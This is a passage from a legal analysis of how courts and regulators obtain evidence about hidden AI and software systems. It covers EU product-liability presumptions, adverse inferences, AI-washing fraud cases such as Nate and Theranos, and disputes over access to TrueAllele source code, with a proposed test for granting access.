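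This last presumption will help claimants more in some countries than in others. A German judge normally has to be firmly convinced of a fact, so having to show only that the fact is likely helps a claimant there a great deal. An Irish judge already decides civil cases on the balance of probabilities, which doesn't seem very different from asking whether a fact is likely.

The directive doesn't cover many disputes about AI. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and lost or corrupted private data. It doesn't help an insurer that bought a useless claims program or a job applicant whom an algorithm rejected unfairly. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in early 2025.

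The directive also applies only to products that reach the market or go into service from December 9, 2026. The original text read "after 9 December," but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports a correction to "after December 8." An app that launched last year stays under the old rules. A major update might bring it under the new ones, because the preamble describes a substantially modified product as essentially new.

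Member states also have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's late-summer 2026 survey listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* adds Slovakia to the finished group, but in late November it still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. At least five of the 27 member states are therefore ready.

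The delay matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If the woman with diabetes lives in a country that has missed the deadline, she can't invoke Article 10 directly against the app's maker, but she can ask the court to read existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. Bulgaria's draft law deals with this by covering products marketed from December 9 even if parliament passes it later.

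National laws may also differ once they are enacted. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test than "excessive difficulties," which may conflict with the directive. Another law firm's guide, Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive*, says it is still unclear whether a small technical failure to disclose will trigger the presumption of defect, or whether key information must be missing.

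### From a chimney sweep's jewel to deleted logs

Courts held missing evidence against the party withholding it long before any statute required them to. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a piece of jewelry and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh the piece, and the shop returned only the empty socket. The boy sued, but the goldsmith would not produce the stones, so nobody could value them. The Chief Justice told the jury to assume that they were the finest that would fit the socket.

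The goldsmith had the evidence, he could easily have produced it, and his shop's dishonesty was the reason the boy couldn't. These facts made the adverse inference very strong. Modern cases about lost records are seldom so clear.

The current version of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force since 2015, governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. It applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the missing files. The judge may presume that the information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or instruct the jury to do so, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.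 Some courts had previously allowed this inference after negligence alone. The committee that drafted the change reasoned that carelessly lost information could have favored either side.

An agency that routinely deleted its spreadsheets every day, as Canadian immigration authorities did with Chinook, would probably escape the inference under this American rule unless it already expected a lawsuit. A developer that retires a model a week after receiving a complaint about it is more likely to face the inference, but the claimant still has to prove intent, and developers often retire models for ordinary reasons. Anyone who expects a dispute about an AI system should therefore immediately ask the holder in writing to keep the particular version, its settings and its logs. The holder could then hardly claim that it didn't know they mattered.

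English courts draw inferences more freely, but they are not required to. In *Royal Mail v. Efobi* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman alleged race discrimination after applying unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs at the company. Royal Mail did not call as witnesses the people who had rejected him. The UK Supreme Court held that the employment tribunal could use common sense in deciding whether to infer anything from their absence, considering, for example, whether they were available and what they could have added. It also held that the tribunal had made no legal error by inferring nothing.

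The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Danfoss* (1989), a case in which employees could not tell how their pay was set. Once a woman showed that women earned less on average than men across a fairly large group of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. The reasoning carries over easily to a pay algorithm that nobody outside the company can inspect.

### SyRI

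The Dutch government lost a court case in 2020 partly because it would not reveal the risk model used in SyRI (System Risk Indication). The program let public bodies combine residents' tax, benefits, housing, education and other records. Software then applied the model and flagged people for possible fraud investigations. Civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued the state, arguing that SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

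The two sides disagreed about what kind of system it was. The challengers feared that it mined large amounts of data for patterns and learned from them. The state replied that it only compared existing records. The District Court of The Hague found that it could not check the state's account, because the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators that went into it. The state said it withheld this information because people who knew the indicators could change their behavior to avoid detection.

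The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the law behind SyRI lacked sufficient safeguards and was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. It was also concerned that officials had used the program only in poorer neighborhoods, and that nobody could tell whether the model was biased without seeing it. The government did not appeal.

The state had to justify interfering with people's privacy, and it had withheld the facts it needed to do so. The judges did not draw an adverse inference in the sense of *Armory*, and they never found that SyRI discriminated or used machine learning. A private company that keeps its model secret doesn't automatically have the same problem, since its opponent often carries the burden of proof. But the state's argument about gaming will come up again whenever an agency uses a hidden scoring system,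 and *SyRI* is a good precedent for replying that the agency may keep the system secret but will then struggle to defend it.

### Disclosing or dropping the claim

Courts sometimes give a party the same choice directly. If a party asks a judge to act on the output of a secret system that the opponent can't examine, the judge hears only the evidence that favors that party. Because the party could have relied on something else, it is fair to make the party either disclose what the opponent needs to examine the system or stop relying on it.

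American criminal law has the clearest examples. In *Jencks v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the government must either show the accused its informants' earlier reports on the matters they testified about or drop the prosecution. *United States v. Michaud* applied the principle to software. The FBI had used a hacking tool to identify visitors to a child abuse website and refused to give the defense the tool's full code. A federal judge in Washington State excluded the evidence in 2016, and the next year prosecutors dismissed the case to keep the code secret.

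That is a severe consequence, which is why judges hesitate to impose it. The 21 refusals to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code suggest that most courts have not forced prosecutors to make this choice. The supplier owns the code, and a murder prosecution could collapse over a company's commercial secret. But the police, not the defendant, chose the supplier, and they could have insisted on a contract that allowed inspection.

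In civil cases, federal judges can order a party to disclose information. If the party disobeys, the judge can bar it from supporting a particular claim or defense, or treat the disputed fact as established. The first sanction suits AI disputes well because it can be narrow. If a software company won't show its logs, a judge could stop it from telling the jury that no employee changed a decision, but still let it defend the program's accuracy with other evidence.

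### The case against presumptions

A holder may have honest reasons to refuse, and in those cases the refusal is weak evidence about whether the claim is true. Logs can contain other customers' medical or financial details. A test set loses much of its value once outsiders have seen it. A small company may need weeks to collect and explain its records, and if its product runs on a larger developer's model, the important files may belong to that developer. A rival might even sue in order to see the holder's secrets.

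Probability makes this clearer. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When a holder refuses to disclose, a judge should update like this:

odds that the claim is false, after the refusal = odds before × (chance that a holder with a false claim refuses ÷ chance that a holder with a true claim refuses)

Imagine that, on the other evidence, the judge puts the chance that the software company's claim is false at 30 percent. Suppose that 90 percent of companies with something to hide would refuse to open their files to a rival, and 60 percent of honest ones would too. The refusal multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the chance that the claim is false rises to about 39 percent. The insurer still loses. Now suppose that the judge offers to let one neutral expert see the files under strict confidentiality and at the insurer's expense.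 Perhaps 80 percent of dishonest companies would still refuse, but only 10 percent of honest ones. The odds go up eightfold, the chance rises to about 77 percent, and the insurer wins. (These percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for how often honest companies refuse.)

A judge with no statute to apply should give a refusal little weight until the holder has turned down a safe and affordable way to disclose. The offer should be in writing and answer the reasons the holder gave for refusing.

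The Product Liability Directive's presumption gives makers a reason to disclose and puts the risk of an unanswered question on the party who could have answered it, so it doesn't depend on silence being strong evidence. Critics can fairly object that a company may pay for a defect its product didn't have. The limits on disclosure orders and the right to rebut the presumption reduce this risk, but a small maker may still settle because explaining its system to a court would cost more than the claim.

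The FTC's rule is easier to defend because a seller chooses what to advertise. The software company could have avoided requests for its test results by not promising that its program beat human adjusters. The maker of the insulin app did not choose to be sued, and it may have said no more about its product than the law required. A presumption against it therefore needs better safeguards than one against a company that couldn't support its own advertising.

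## Collecting the records that show what the system does

Ordinary business records, such as emails, staff rosters and bank statements, disproved most of the exaggerated technology claims that US authorities have exposed, without anyone needing to examine a model. This helps a litigant with a small budget, since a request for invoices costs less than a request for source code and is harder to refuse on trade secret grounds.

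### Nate

Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in 2018. A customer who found sneakers on a retailer's website could tap once, and Nate would choose the size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order for a $1 fee. In its complaint against Saniger, the SEC alleges that he told investors AI did this work, and that one pitch deck called Nate a digital assistant "able to transact online without human intervention." Investors put in more than $42 million.

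In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's survey of such cases, reports that he pleaded not guilty and that the criminal court set a status conference for November 5, 2026. There were no reports of a trial by early December, so the government's account below is still an allegation.

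Before a venture capital fund invested in Nate, one of its employees asked Saniger how often "a human needs to get involved." He replied by email in February 2020 that the success rate ranged from 93 to 97 percent, and exceeded 99 percent on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. He said these figures covered "the automation piece only," left out problems such as declined cards, and assumed that Nate's users represented the entire world. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually every order by hand at the time.

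The investor had asked about the failure rate "today," and most readers would take the percentages in the email as an answer to that question. Saniger's lawyers could still argue that the email described how one component would perform for an imaginary set of users. If the investor had asked how many of last month's orders a person had helped process, the answer would have left much less room for dispute.

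As evidence of the true automation rate, the SEC cites a Slack message of June 11, 2021, in which an employee told Saniger that the rate was "essentially zero." The company also had a dashboard that displayed the rate. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and told employees to keep the rate secret, saying the data was a "trade secret."

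Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold an automation rate, because a rival can't learn how to build the software from a single percentage, although that percentage can show that the software doesn't work. Even if the rate deserved protection, a protective order would be enough.

The SEC alleges that Saniger also told his automation engineers not to discuss their progress with other employees, so most of the staff didn't know whether the AI worked. An investigator who interviewed Nate's sales team might have heard sincere but wrong answers. It is better to find out first who could open the dashboard, and then interview those people.

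The public first learned about Nate's methods in 2022 from The Information, a technology news site. Two people with direct knowledge told its reporter that workers in the Philippines had entered customers' details by hand for a significant portion of the 2021 transactions. That implies less manual work than an automation rate of zero would, but the accounts may describe different months. The SEC accepts that from the fall of 2021 Nate completed many orders with "bots," scripts that work only on websites they have been prepared for. Saniger had mocked bots in his pitch deck for crashing whenever a shop changed its pages. Nate's automation rate could therefore have been well above zero in December 2021 while its claim about AI was still false. An investigator should ask for monthly figures that separate orders completed by AI, by simpler scripts and by people.

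Customers also held useful evidence. Saniger allegedly told one investor that an order took 10 seconds on average, but The Information's sources said that Nate sometimes placed orders hours after the customer tapped the button. Customers could have checked this by comparing the time of the tap with the time on the retailer's confirmation email.

After the article, Nate failed to raise more money. Gehan reported in *Coatue-Backed 'AI' Shopping Startup Nate Has Slashed Most Staff* that the company had stopped processing payments and cut most of its staff. Nate dissolved in January 2023.

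### What to ask for

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Automation dashboard and the data behind it | The share of jobs finished without a person, month by month | The company chose what to count as automated |
| Staff rosters and contractor invoices | How many hours people spent on the task | The workers may have had other duties |
| Cloud and model-supplier bills | Whether a model ran often enough to do the work | Staff may have ignored or corrected its output |
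| Error and correction logs | How often the system failed, and who fixed the result | Staff may make corrections somewhere that keeps no log |
| Tests from before launch | What the company knew when it started advertising | They may concern an earlier version |
| Demonstration scripts and messages about them | Who was standing by, and which cases the company picked | Honest companies rehearse too |
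| Statements to investors, customers, regulators and job applicants | Contradictions between audiences | The product may have changed in between |

Pre-launch tests are a good place to begin. Fleischaker, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, advises companies in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) to keep testing and performance records from the time they make a claim. A company that follows this advice can hand over the records in a day, so one that needs two months to find them may not have had much evidence when it advertised.

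Invoices become more useful with some arithmetic. Return to the software company that says no employee changed a windshield decision between January and March 2026. Suppose the program handled 30,000 claims in that period and an adjuster needs six minutes to decide one by hand. Then:

largest share decided by hand = (hours worked × 60) ÷ (minutes per claim × number of claims)

If the company's invoices and payroll show 150 hours of work on claims, staff could have decided at most 5 percent of them from scratch. If they show 2,900 hours, staff could have decided up to 97 percent, and the company has to explain what work they did in that time.

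The low figure supports the company's claim but doesn't prove it. An employee who only glances at each finished decision and overrules the odd ones might need 15 seconds per decision, so 150 hours would be enough to check 36,000 of them. The payroll would therefore rule out an operation like the one alleged at Nate, but not a small team quietly correcting mistakes. To detect such a team, the insurer needs the logs of who changed which decision and when.

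Suppliers' bills can provide similar evidence. If a company says its program decided 30,000 claims, and the program must call an outside developer's model at least once per claim, a bill for only 4,000 calls shows that something else decided at least 26,000 of them. A bill for 30,000 calls is weaker evidence that the program decided them all, since a company can run a model and throw away its answers.

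Companies can also fake records. Prosecutors in Brooklyn allege that two executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software, invented at least 90 percent of its reported revenue. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), they allegedly signed contracts with sham customers and sent investors' money to them and back to make it look like sales revenue. Staffing agencies, cloud providers and banks keep their own copies of invoices and payments, which US litigants can subpoena. When a company's copy differs from a supplier's, the supplier usually has less reason to lie.

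Insiders are often the quickest route to the right document, as they were for The Information's reporter. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the agency. The rule doesn't give private litigants the same help, but they can question former employees under oath.

### How other claims came apart

Two of the six cases below concern Theranos and Nikola, which sold no AI. They are relevant because outsiders could not examine those companies' products either.

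| Company | Claim | Alleged reality | What exposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos (blood tests) | Its device ran a broad range of tests on a few drops of blood | It ran only a few; most samples went through modified commercial machines | Former employees, who spoke to a reporter, and a laboratory inspection | Settled with the SEC without admission; a jury later convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors |
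| Nikola (trucks) | A video seemed to show a prototype driving | The truck was rolling downhill | Employees' messages and the slope of the road | Paid $125 million without admission; a jury convicted the founder, Trevor Milton, whom President Trump pardoned in 2025 |
| Kubient (advertising) | Its AI caught about 300 percent more ad fraud than rival products | It had analyzed no real data | No customer data lay behind its reported results | Chief executive pleaded guilty; sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
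| Delphia (investment) | Its AI predicted which companies were "about to make it big" | It lacked the AI abilities it advertised | Its own admissions to SEC examiners | Paid $225,000 without admission |
| Global Predictions (investment) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The SEC found the claim false or misleading | It could not produce supporting documents | Paid $175,000 without admission |
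| Apple (phones) | Advertisements showed a more personal Siri assistant | The features were not ready when the phones went on sale | Apple's announcement that it was delaying them | Settled a consumer class action |

Nikola's video was the easiest of these to check. In 2020 Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nikola's shares fell, published the messages and identified the stretch of road. That financial interest was a reason to check the report carefully, but anyone could go and look at the hill. Nikola answered that it had described the truck only as "in motion," not as moving under its own power. This was literally true, which shows why a claim needs its conditions written out.

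Checking Apple's claims required only comparing when it advertised its AI features with when it released them. Fleischaker reports that the National Advertising Division keeps finding companies that market AI features before releasing them. The records to request in such cases are the release schedule and the internal messages about whether the company would meet it.

Bank statements can be enough when the product is supposed to trade, because the bot's claimed abilities hardly matter if the money never reached an exchange. In September 2025 the SEC sued 5 Fruits Enterprises, a Las Vegas firm that had raised $4.7 million for options trading by bots. Bloomberg Government's *Vegas Firm's Options Trading Bots Didn't Really Exist, SEC Says* (2025) reports the agency's allegation that the firm had no automated trading technology and spent most of the money on personal expenses and payments to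 earlier investors. Nicholson's *SEC Charges Texas Man With $12.3 Million Crypto Trading Fraud* describes a very similar complaint about AI-powered cryptocurrency bots.

Quinn Emanuel expects Saniger's case to be the first about AI disclosures to test the government's theories at trial, but a jury has already decided a closely related question. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that a federal jury in California found that Japheth Dillman had deceived investors by saying an automated trading platform was running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement. Testimony from someone who knows that a platform isn't running can make expert evidence about its code almost unnecessary.

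### Cars that drive themselves

Carmakers make autonomy claims to the public and also file reports with regulators, so contradictions are easier to find. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, spent years predicting that its cars would soon drive themselves, while the company told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its software was a driver-assistance system that a person had to supervise constantly. After a call with a Tesla engineer in 2021, DMV staff wrote in a memo that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality." The memo became public through a records request.

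The DMV formally accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability." In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that the use of "Autopilot" broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the DMV dropped the suspension, saying Tesla had stopped using the term in California. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

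Tesla's own manuals told drivers to stay attentive, so nobody in this case needed to examine the software. The two sides disagreed on whether those warnings corrected the impression left by the name. A judge should look early for documents like these, in which the holder has already admitted how the system works.

A company that runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat is harder to check because the human help may come from an office. A remote driver steers the car. A remote assistant answers queries the car sends, such as whether it may cross a line to pass a parked truck, and the car does the driving. The claim "no human driver" can be true of a taxi with remote assistants but is false while a remote driver is steering.

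In November 2023, The New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned mostly by General Motors, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. The two figures are compatible. At 10 miles an hour, a car takes 24 minutes to travel four miles, and 3 percent of that is 43 seconds, so one 43-second session every four miles would fit both. Vogt added that cars often requested help in advance and then solved the problem before anyone looked. To tell how much the cars relied on people, an investigator would need a log of how long each session lasted and what the person did.

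Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. If those figures are right, each assistant covered more than 40 cars, so remote staff can't have been doing most of the driving. But nobody can tell from them how often the cars would have been stuck without help.

California has also collected disengagement reports for about a decade. A disengagement happens when the automated system fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. The reports help track one company on the same roads from year to year. They are a poor way to compare companies because each has some discretion over which takeovers to report and can improve its rate by driving on quiet suburban streets.

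### Staged demonstrations

Tesla's 2016 disengagement report can also help in judging a demonstration. In October 2016 the company published a video of a car driving itself through the suburbs of Palo Alto, with a caption that said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Its report to the state for that year listed 182 disengagements in 550 miles, about one every three miles. In a 2022 deposition, Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, testified that the team had mapped the route in advance with technology that customers' cars didn't have. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and one car hit a fence while trying to park.

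A viewer sees only the take that the company chose to publish. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A system that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so anyone watching a recorded demonstration needs to know how many attempts the company made.

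A live demonstration removes that problem, but it doesn't rule out hidden human help. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby while investors watched Nate make test purchases. He also allegedly gave the engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could rush through any orders those people placed later. If so, an investor who tried the app privately would still have seen a staged demonstration.

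Having engineers nearby isn't always deceptive. A company demonstrating a surgical robot should have someone ready to stop it. But the audience needs to know who was standing by, what they could do and whether they did it.

A court or regulator that wants an unrehearsed demonstration should control the cases, the timing and the identity of the user. For the windshield program, an order might read:

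> Over two weeks, the examiner will submit 200 windshield claims that the company has not seen, mixing them with the insurer's ordinary claims and choosing when to send them. The company will run version 3.2 without changes and will not learn which claims belong to the test. It will keep all logs and staff schedules for those weeks and then hand them over. Every submission counts, including those on which the program crashes or gives no answer.

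The last sentence prevents the company from blaming a technical fault and trying again without saying so. Spreading the claims over two weeks answers the company's fair objection that any product can perform badly for an afternoon.

Submitting many orders at once is another good way to look for hidden staff. Twenty people who each need five minutes per order can complete 240 orders an hour, so 500 orders would keep them busy for more than two hours. Software would normally finish much sooner. Slow results justify asking for the staff schedule, though they don't prove that people are involved, because some systems limit how much work they accept at a time. A slowdown during public holidays in the Philippines justifies the same request, since it may mean that staff work there.

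### What the records miss

The cases in this section are a biased sample. Regulators and prosecutors have limited staff, and they prefer to pursue claims that a document can refute. It is fairly easy to show that a company had no AI or analyzed no data, but far harder to prove that a working program is slightly worse than its maker says, and few agencies would think it worth the effort. The iLearningEngines case is an extreme example. Prosecutors announced it as a fraud on investors excited about AI, but Debevoise points out that the charges concern fake customers and revenue, and don't depend on whether the software worked.

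Many of the cases also ended in settlements. Theranos, Nikola, Delphia and Global Predictions all settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. A company may settle because the findings are true, or because a penalty of $175,000 is cheaper than a trial. Quinn Emanuel concludes that the limits of liability for AI washing remain poorly defined. The convictions and guilty pleas are better evidence, but they concern blatant lies. A judge shouldn't infer from these cases that business records will usually resolve a dispute about a hidden system.

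Records are therefore better evidence of autonomy than of capability. Suppose the software company hands over everything, and the logs show that employees changed three decisions out of 30,000. That is strong evidence for the company's claim that the program works without human help, but the insurer still doesn't know whether the program refused too many valid insurance claims. Appeals and complaints offer a clue, but many customers who are wrongly refused coverage for a $400 windshield pay for it themselves. Their cases look the same as correct refusals in the company's files, so someone would have to decide a sample of the claims again to estimate how many there are.

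## Getting access without making the system public

The insurer's expert needs the original files to decide a sample of the windshield claims again, and probably a working copy of version 3.2 to see how it handles them. The software company will say that the program is a trade secret. A judge then has to decide what the company must disclose, to whom and under what conditions. The longest line of American decisions on these questions comes from criminal cases about DNA software, in which defendants asked for source code that its owner refused to release.

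### TrueAllele

TrueAllele analyzes samples that mix several people's DNA or contain very little of it. For each suspect it estimates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person did instead

The program's owner, Cybergenetics, publishes the method and lets outsiders try the software, but treats the 170,000 lines of source code as a trade secret.

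In 2012, California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with murdering a 17-year-old girl in 1977. One laboratory found that he matched a sample from the victim, and that about one in 10,000 African Americans would also match it. The TrueAllele software calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer asked for the source code to question Mark Perlin, the founder of the company behind TrueAllele, about the gap between the two figures. The trial judge ordered disclosure, with a protective order to follow, and excluded the TrueAllele results when the prosecution still refused.

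In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*, the California Court of Appeal overturned an order to disclose a program's source code to the defense. It held that a defendant must make a "particularized showing" that a trade secret is relevant and necessary to the defense. Chubbs's expert had written that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but he didn't explain how he would use it or what it might reveal. The defense already had the manuals, the patent documents and many published articles.

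Six years later, the New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite result in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors had used TrueAllele to link Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask found after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. The court gave his experts access, under a protective order, to the source code and to records of testing, bugs and changes. It told trial judges to consider whether expert testimony supports the request, how specific the request is, how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, and anything unusual about the case.

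Pickett's request was better prepared. His expert, a systems engineer named Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of two similar programs, and he filed a 24-page declaration listing what he needed and why he had to run the program as well as read it. Pickett could also point to the hidden rule in FST, New York City's program. The rule took effect whenever certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97, and FST's validation studies hadn't mentioned it. The *Chubbs* court ruled before anyone audited FST, so it didn't have this example of what a description of a method can leave out.

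Perlin cited the code's length in both cases. In California he said that nobody would learn much from reading 170,000 lines, and the court refused access. In New Jersey he estimated that reading them at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The judges there concluded from this estimate that the supervised visit his company had offered, where reviewers could take only handwritten notes, was not real access.

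In *Pickett*, the court relied on some weak evidence. Prosecutors asked it to reconsider, arguing in a motion summarized by Cybergenetics that testing had uncovered the faults in both FST and STRmix, a rival program. The developers of STRmix (2021) also objected to how the court and the briefs had described their software, and said that three outside inspections of the code had found no fault affecting its performance. The court accepted in its opinion that testing found the STRmix errors first. FST is a better example of why access to code matters, since the court found that reading its code was crucial. The trial court issued a protective order on March 1, 2021, according to *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of rulings.

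Pickett's success is still rare. When deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, courts that follow *Frye* ask whether experts in the field generally accept a method, while *Daubert* courts look more directly at whether it is reliable. The 24 proceedings that Cen and colleagues surveyed break down by test as follows.

| Courts | Refused the source code | Ordered disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| State courts using *Frye* | 12 | 1 |
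| Georgia, with a test close to *Frye* | 4 | 0 |
| Virginia, with a mixed test | 2 | 1 |
| State courts using *Daubert* | 3 | 0 |
| Federal courts using *Daubert* | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 3 |

The figures are too small to show that *Daubert* judges order disclosure more often, though they might be expected to because they are supposed to ask whether anyone can test a method. The three successful requests were all fairly recent, and all relied on errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. In the federal case, *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, Cybergenetics was unwilling to disclose the code but proposed conditions in case the judge ordered it to. According to Matthews (2022), a computer scientist who had filed a brief in *Pickett*, the court's order covered the version used in that case and the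 outside code it depended on.

Newer cases don't all follow *Pickett*. The National Law Review reported in March 2026 that another appeals court had refused a defendant the code, partly because of the independent testing already done. Five unconnected programs had produced a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. That agreement is a good reason to refuse the code, because a coding error in one program is unlikely to appear in five others. The agreement is less reassuring if all six programs share a mistaken assumption about how DNA mixtures behave, though reading TrueAllele's code might not reveal that either.

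### Loomis and the missing local data

A challenger may need other information more than a secret formula. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a judge had considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sending him to prison. The company wouldn't reveal how it weighed the answers that went into the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no violation of his rights, noting that he could check his own answers and criminal record for mistakes and dispute the resulting score, and that earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate.

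The court did require future COMPAS scores to come with a written warning that the method was secret, the scores were based on data about groups, and nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. Cen and colleagues object that a defendant who sees only his own answers and score can't tell whether the score reflects his own record, a pattern in his group, or a program poorly suited to Wisconsin's population.

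The formula alone wouldn't have shown Loomis how well the risk scores predicted reoffending. For that, he needed the scores of past Wisconsin defendants and a record of who reoffended. A court could order the disclosure of those figures, with names removed, and leave the company's formula secret. The company would also have found it harder to refuse a request for this data, because its main objection was to revealing the formula.

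### Asking for the right thing

Asking for source code can be a mistake even for a rich litigant. X and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, are suing Apple and OpenAI, claiming that the deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone unlawfully shut out xAI's chatbot, Grok. They said they needed OpenAI's source code to answer any argument that adding Grok was technically impossible. In January 2026, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused their request (*X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al*, 2026).

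He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He added that even if it were relevant, a party seeking something so sensitive must first try to get the information elsewhere. OpenAI had already produced technical documents about the connection between ChatGPT and the iPhone. It had also offered to give up any argument about feasibility that depended on its source code.

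That offer was worth more to X than it may have seemed. A promise not to make an argument is easy to check, and it would have removed the stated reason for wanting the code. A judge should ask for such a promise before ordering access, but it works only when the holder can do without the argument. The software company couldn't promise not to argue that version 3.2 is accurate, because the insurer's lawsuit is about its accuracy.

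Requests can also fail because of how they are worded. Derek Mobley, who says that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability, asked for the data Workday had used to check one of its tools for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no evaluation data existed. Workday's fact sheet mentioned statistical testing for bias, but according to Cen and colleagues the court accepted the answer. It would be safer to ask for "any comparison of how often the software rejected applicants of different races, whatever Workday calls the software or the comparison."

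Mobley also wanted records of who had applied and what scores they received. Workday said the records belonged to the employers that used its software, and the employers told him to ask Workday, which had them on its servers. In a dispute like this, the judge can order the employers to consent and the software company to retrieve the records.

### A three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test for disputes like these. It isn't binding on any court, but it builds on questions American judges already ask. Suppose the insurer has canceled its subscription and can no longer run version 3.2.

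The judge starts by comparing what each side has, including models, data, documents, logs, computing power, software tools and expertise. The request fails if the insurer can already prove its case, or if it couldn't do so even with everything the company has. Here the insurer has only the program's past decisions, while the company has the program and its logs, so the judge moves to the next step.

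The second part sets a baseline, which is the least access the insurer needs to reproduce the problem it is suing over. That would be query access (black-box access), so that the insurer could run old windshield claims through version 3.2. The insurer may ask for something else if:

benefit of the request ÷ risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline ÷ risk of the baseline

The benefit is what the insurer gains. The risk is what the company could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. With invented scores out of ten, the comparison might look like this:

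| Request | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access (the baseline) | 6 | 3 | 2 | Allowed |
| Full weights | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | Refused |
| Sample of logs, with customers' names removed | 7 | 3 | 2.3 | Allowed |

The weights would let an expert study how the program works internally, but a leak would give rivals the whole product. The logs score higher than query access because they also show which decisions employees changed, and a rival couldn't use them to rebuild the program.

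In the third part, the company may offer a substitute. The judge should accept it only if it would serve the insurer's purpose equally well and its ratio is at least as good as the request's. A neutral expert's report on the logs might qualify, but a summary by the company's own staff would not, because the insurer couldn't check it for omissions. In the Workday case, the company offered Mobley an inadequate substitute, the data from which its software had learned to recognize skills, which couldn't show how the software had treated actual applicants. A holder who can't accept any disclosure may offer to let the court draw an adverse inference instead.

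An obvious objection is that benefit and risk have no common unit. The insurer gains evidence and the company risks losing business, so how can a judge divide one by the other? Cen and colleagues say only that the units must be consistent, but some algebra gives a better answer. The same inequality can be written as:

benefit of the request ÷ benefit of the baseline ≥ risk of the request ÷ risk of the baseline

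The test now compares benefit with benefit and risk with risk, so the units cancel. The judge only has to ask whether the request multiplies the benefit by at least as much as it multiplies the risk. A request for the weights fails because they are 1.3 times as useful as query access but 3.3 times as risky. A request for the log sample passes because it is more useful and no riskier.

The scores themselves are a bigger problem. A request with a benefit of 9 and a risk of 4 passes with a ratio of 2.25, but if another judge scores the risk at 5, it fails with a ratio of 1.8. Nobody can measure the risk of a leak that precisely. The scores may also only rank requests, so that an 8 is more useful than a 6 but not necessarily a third more useful, in which case the ratios mean very little. The test is reliable when the gap is as wide as it is for the weights, but in a close case the judge's reasons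 matter more than the arithmetic.

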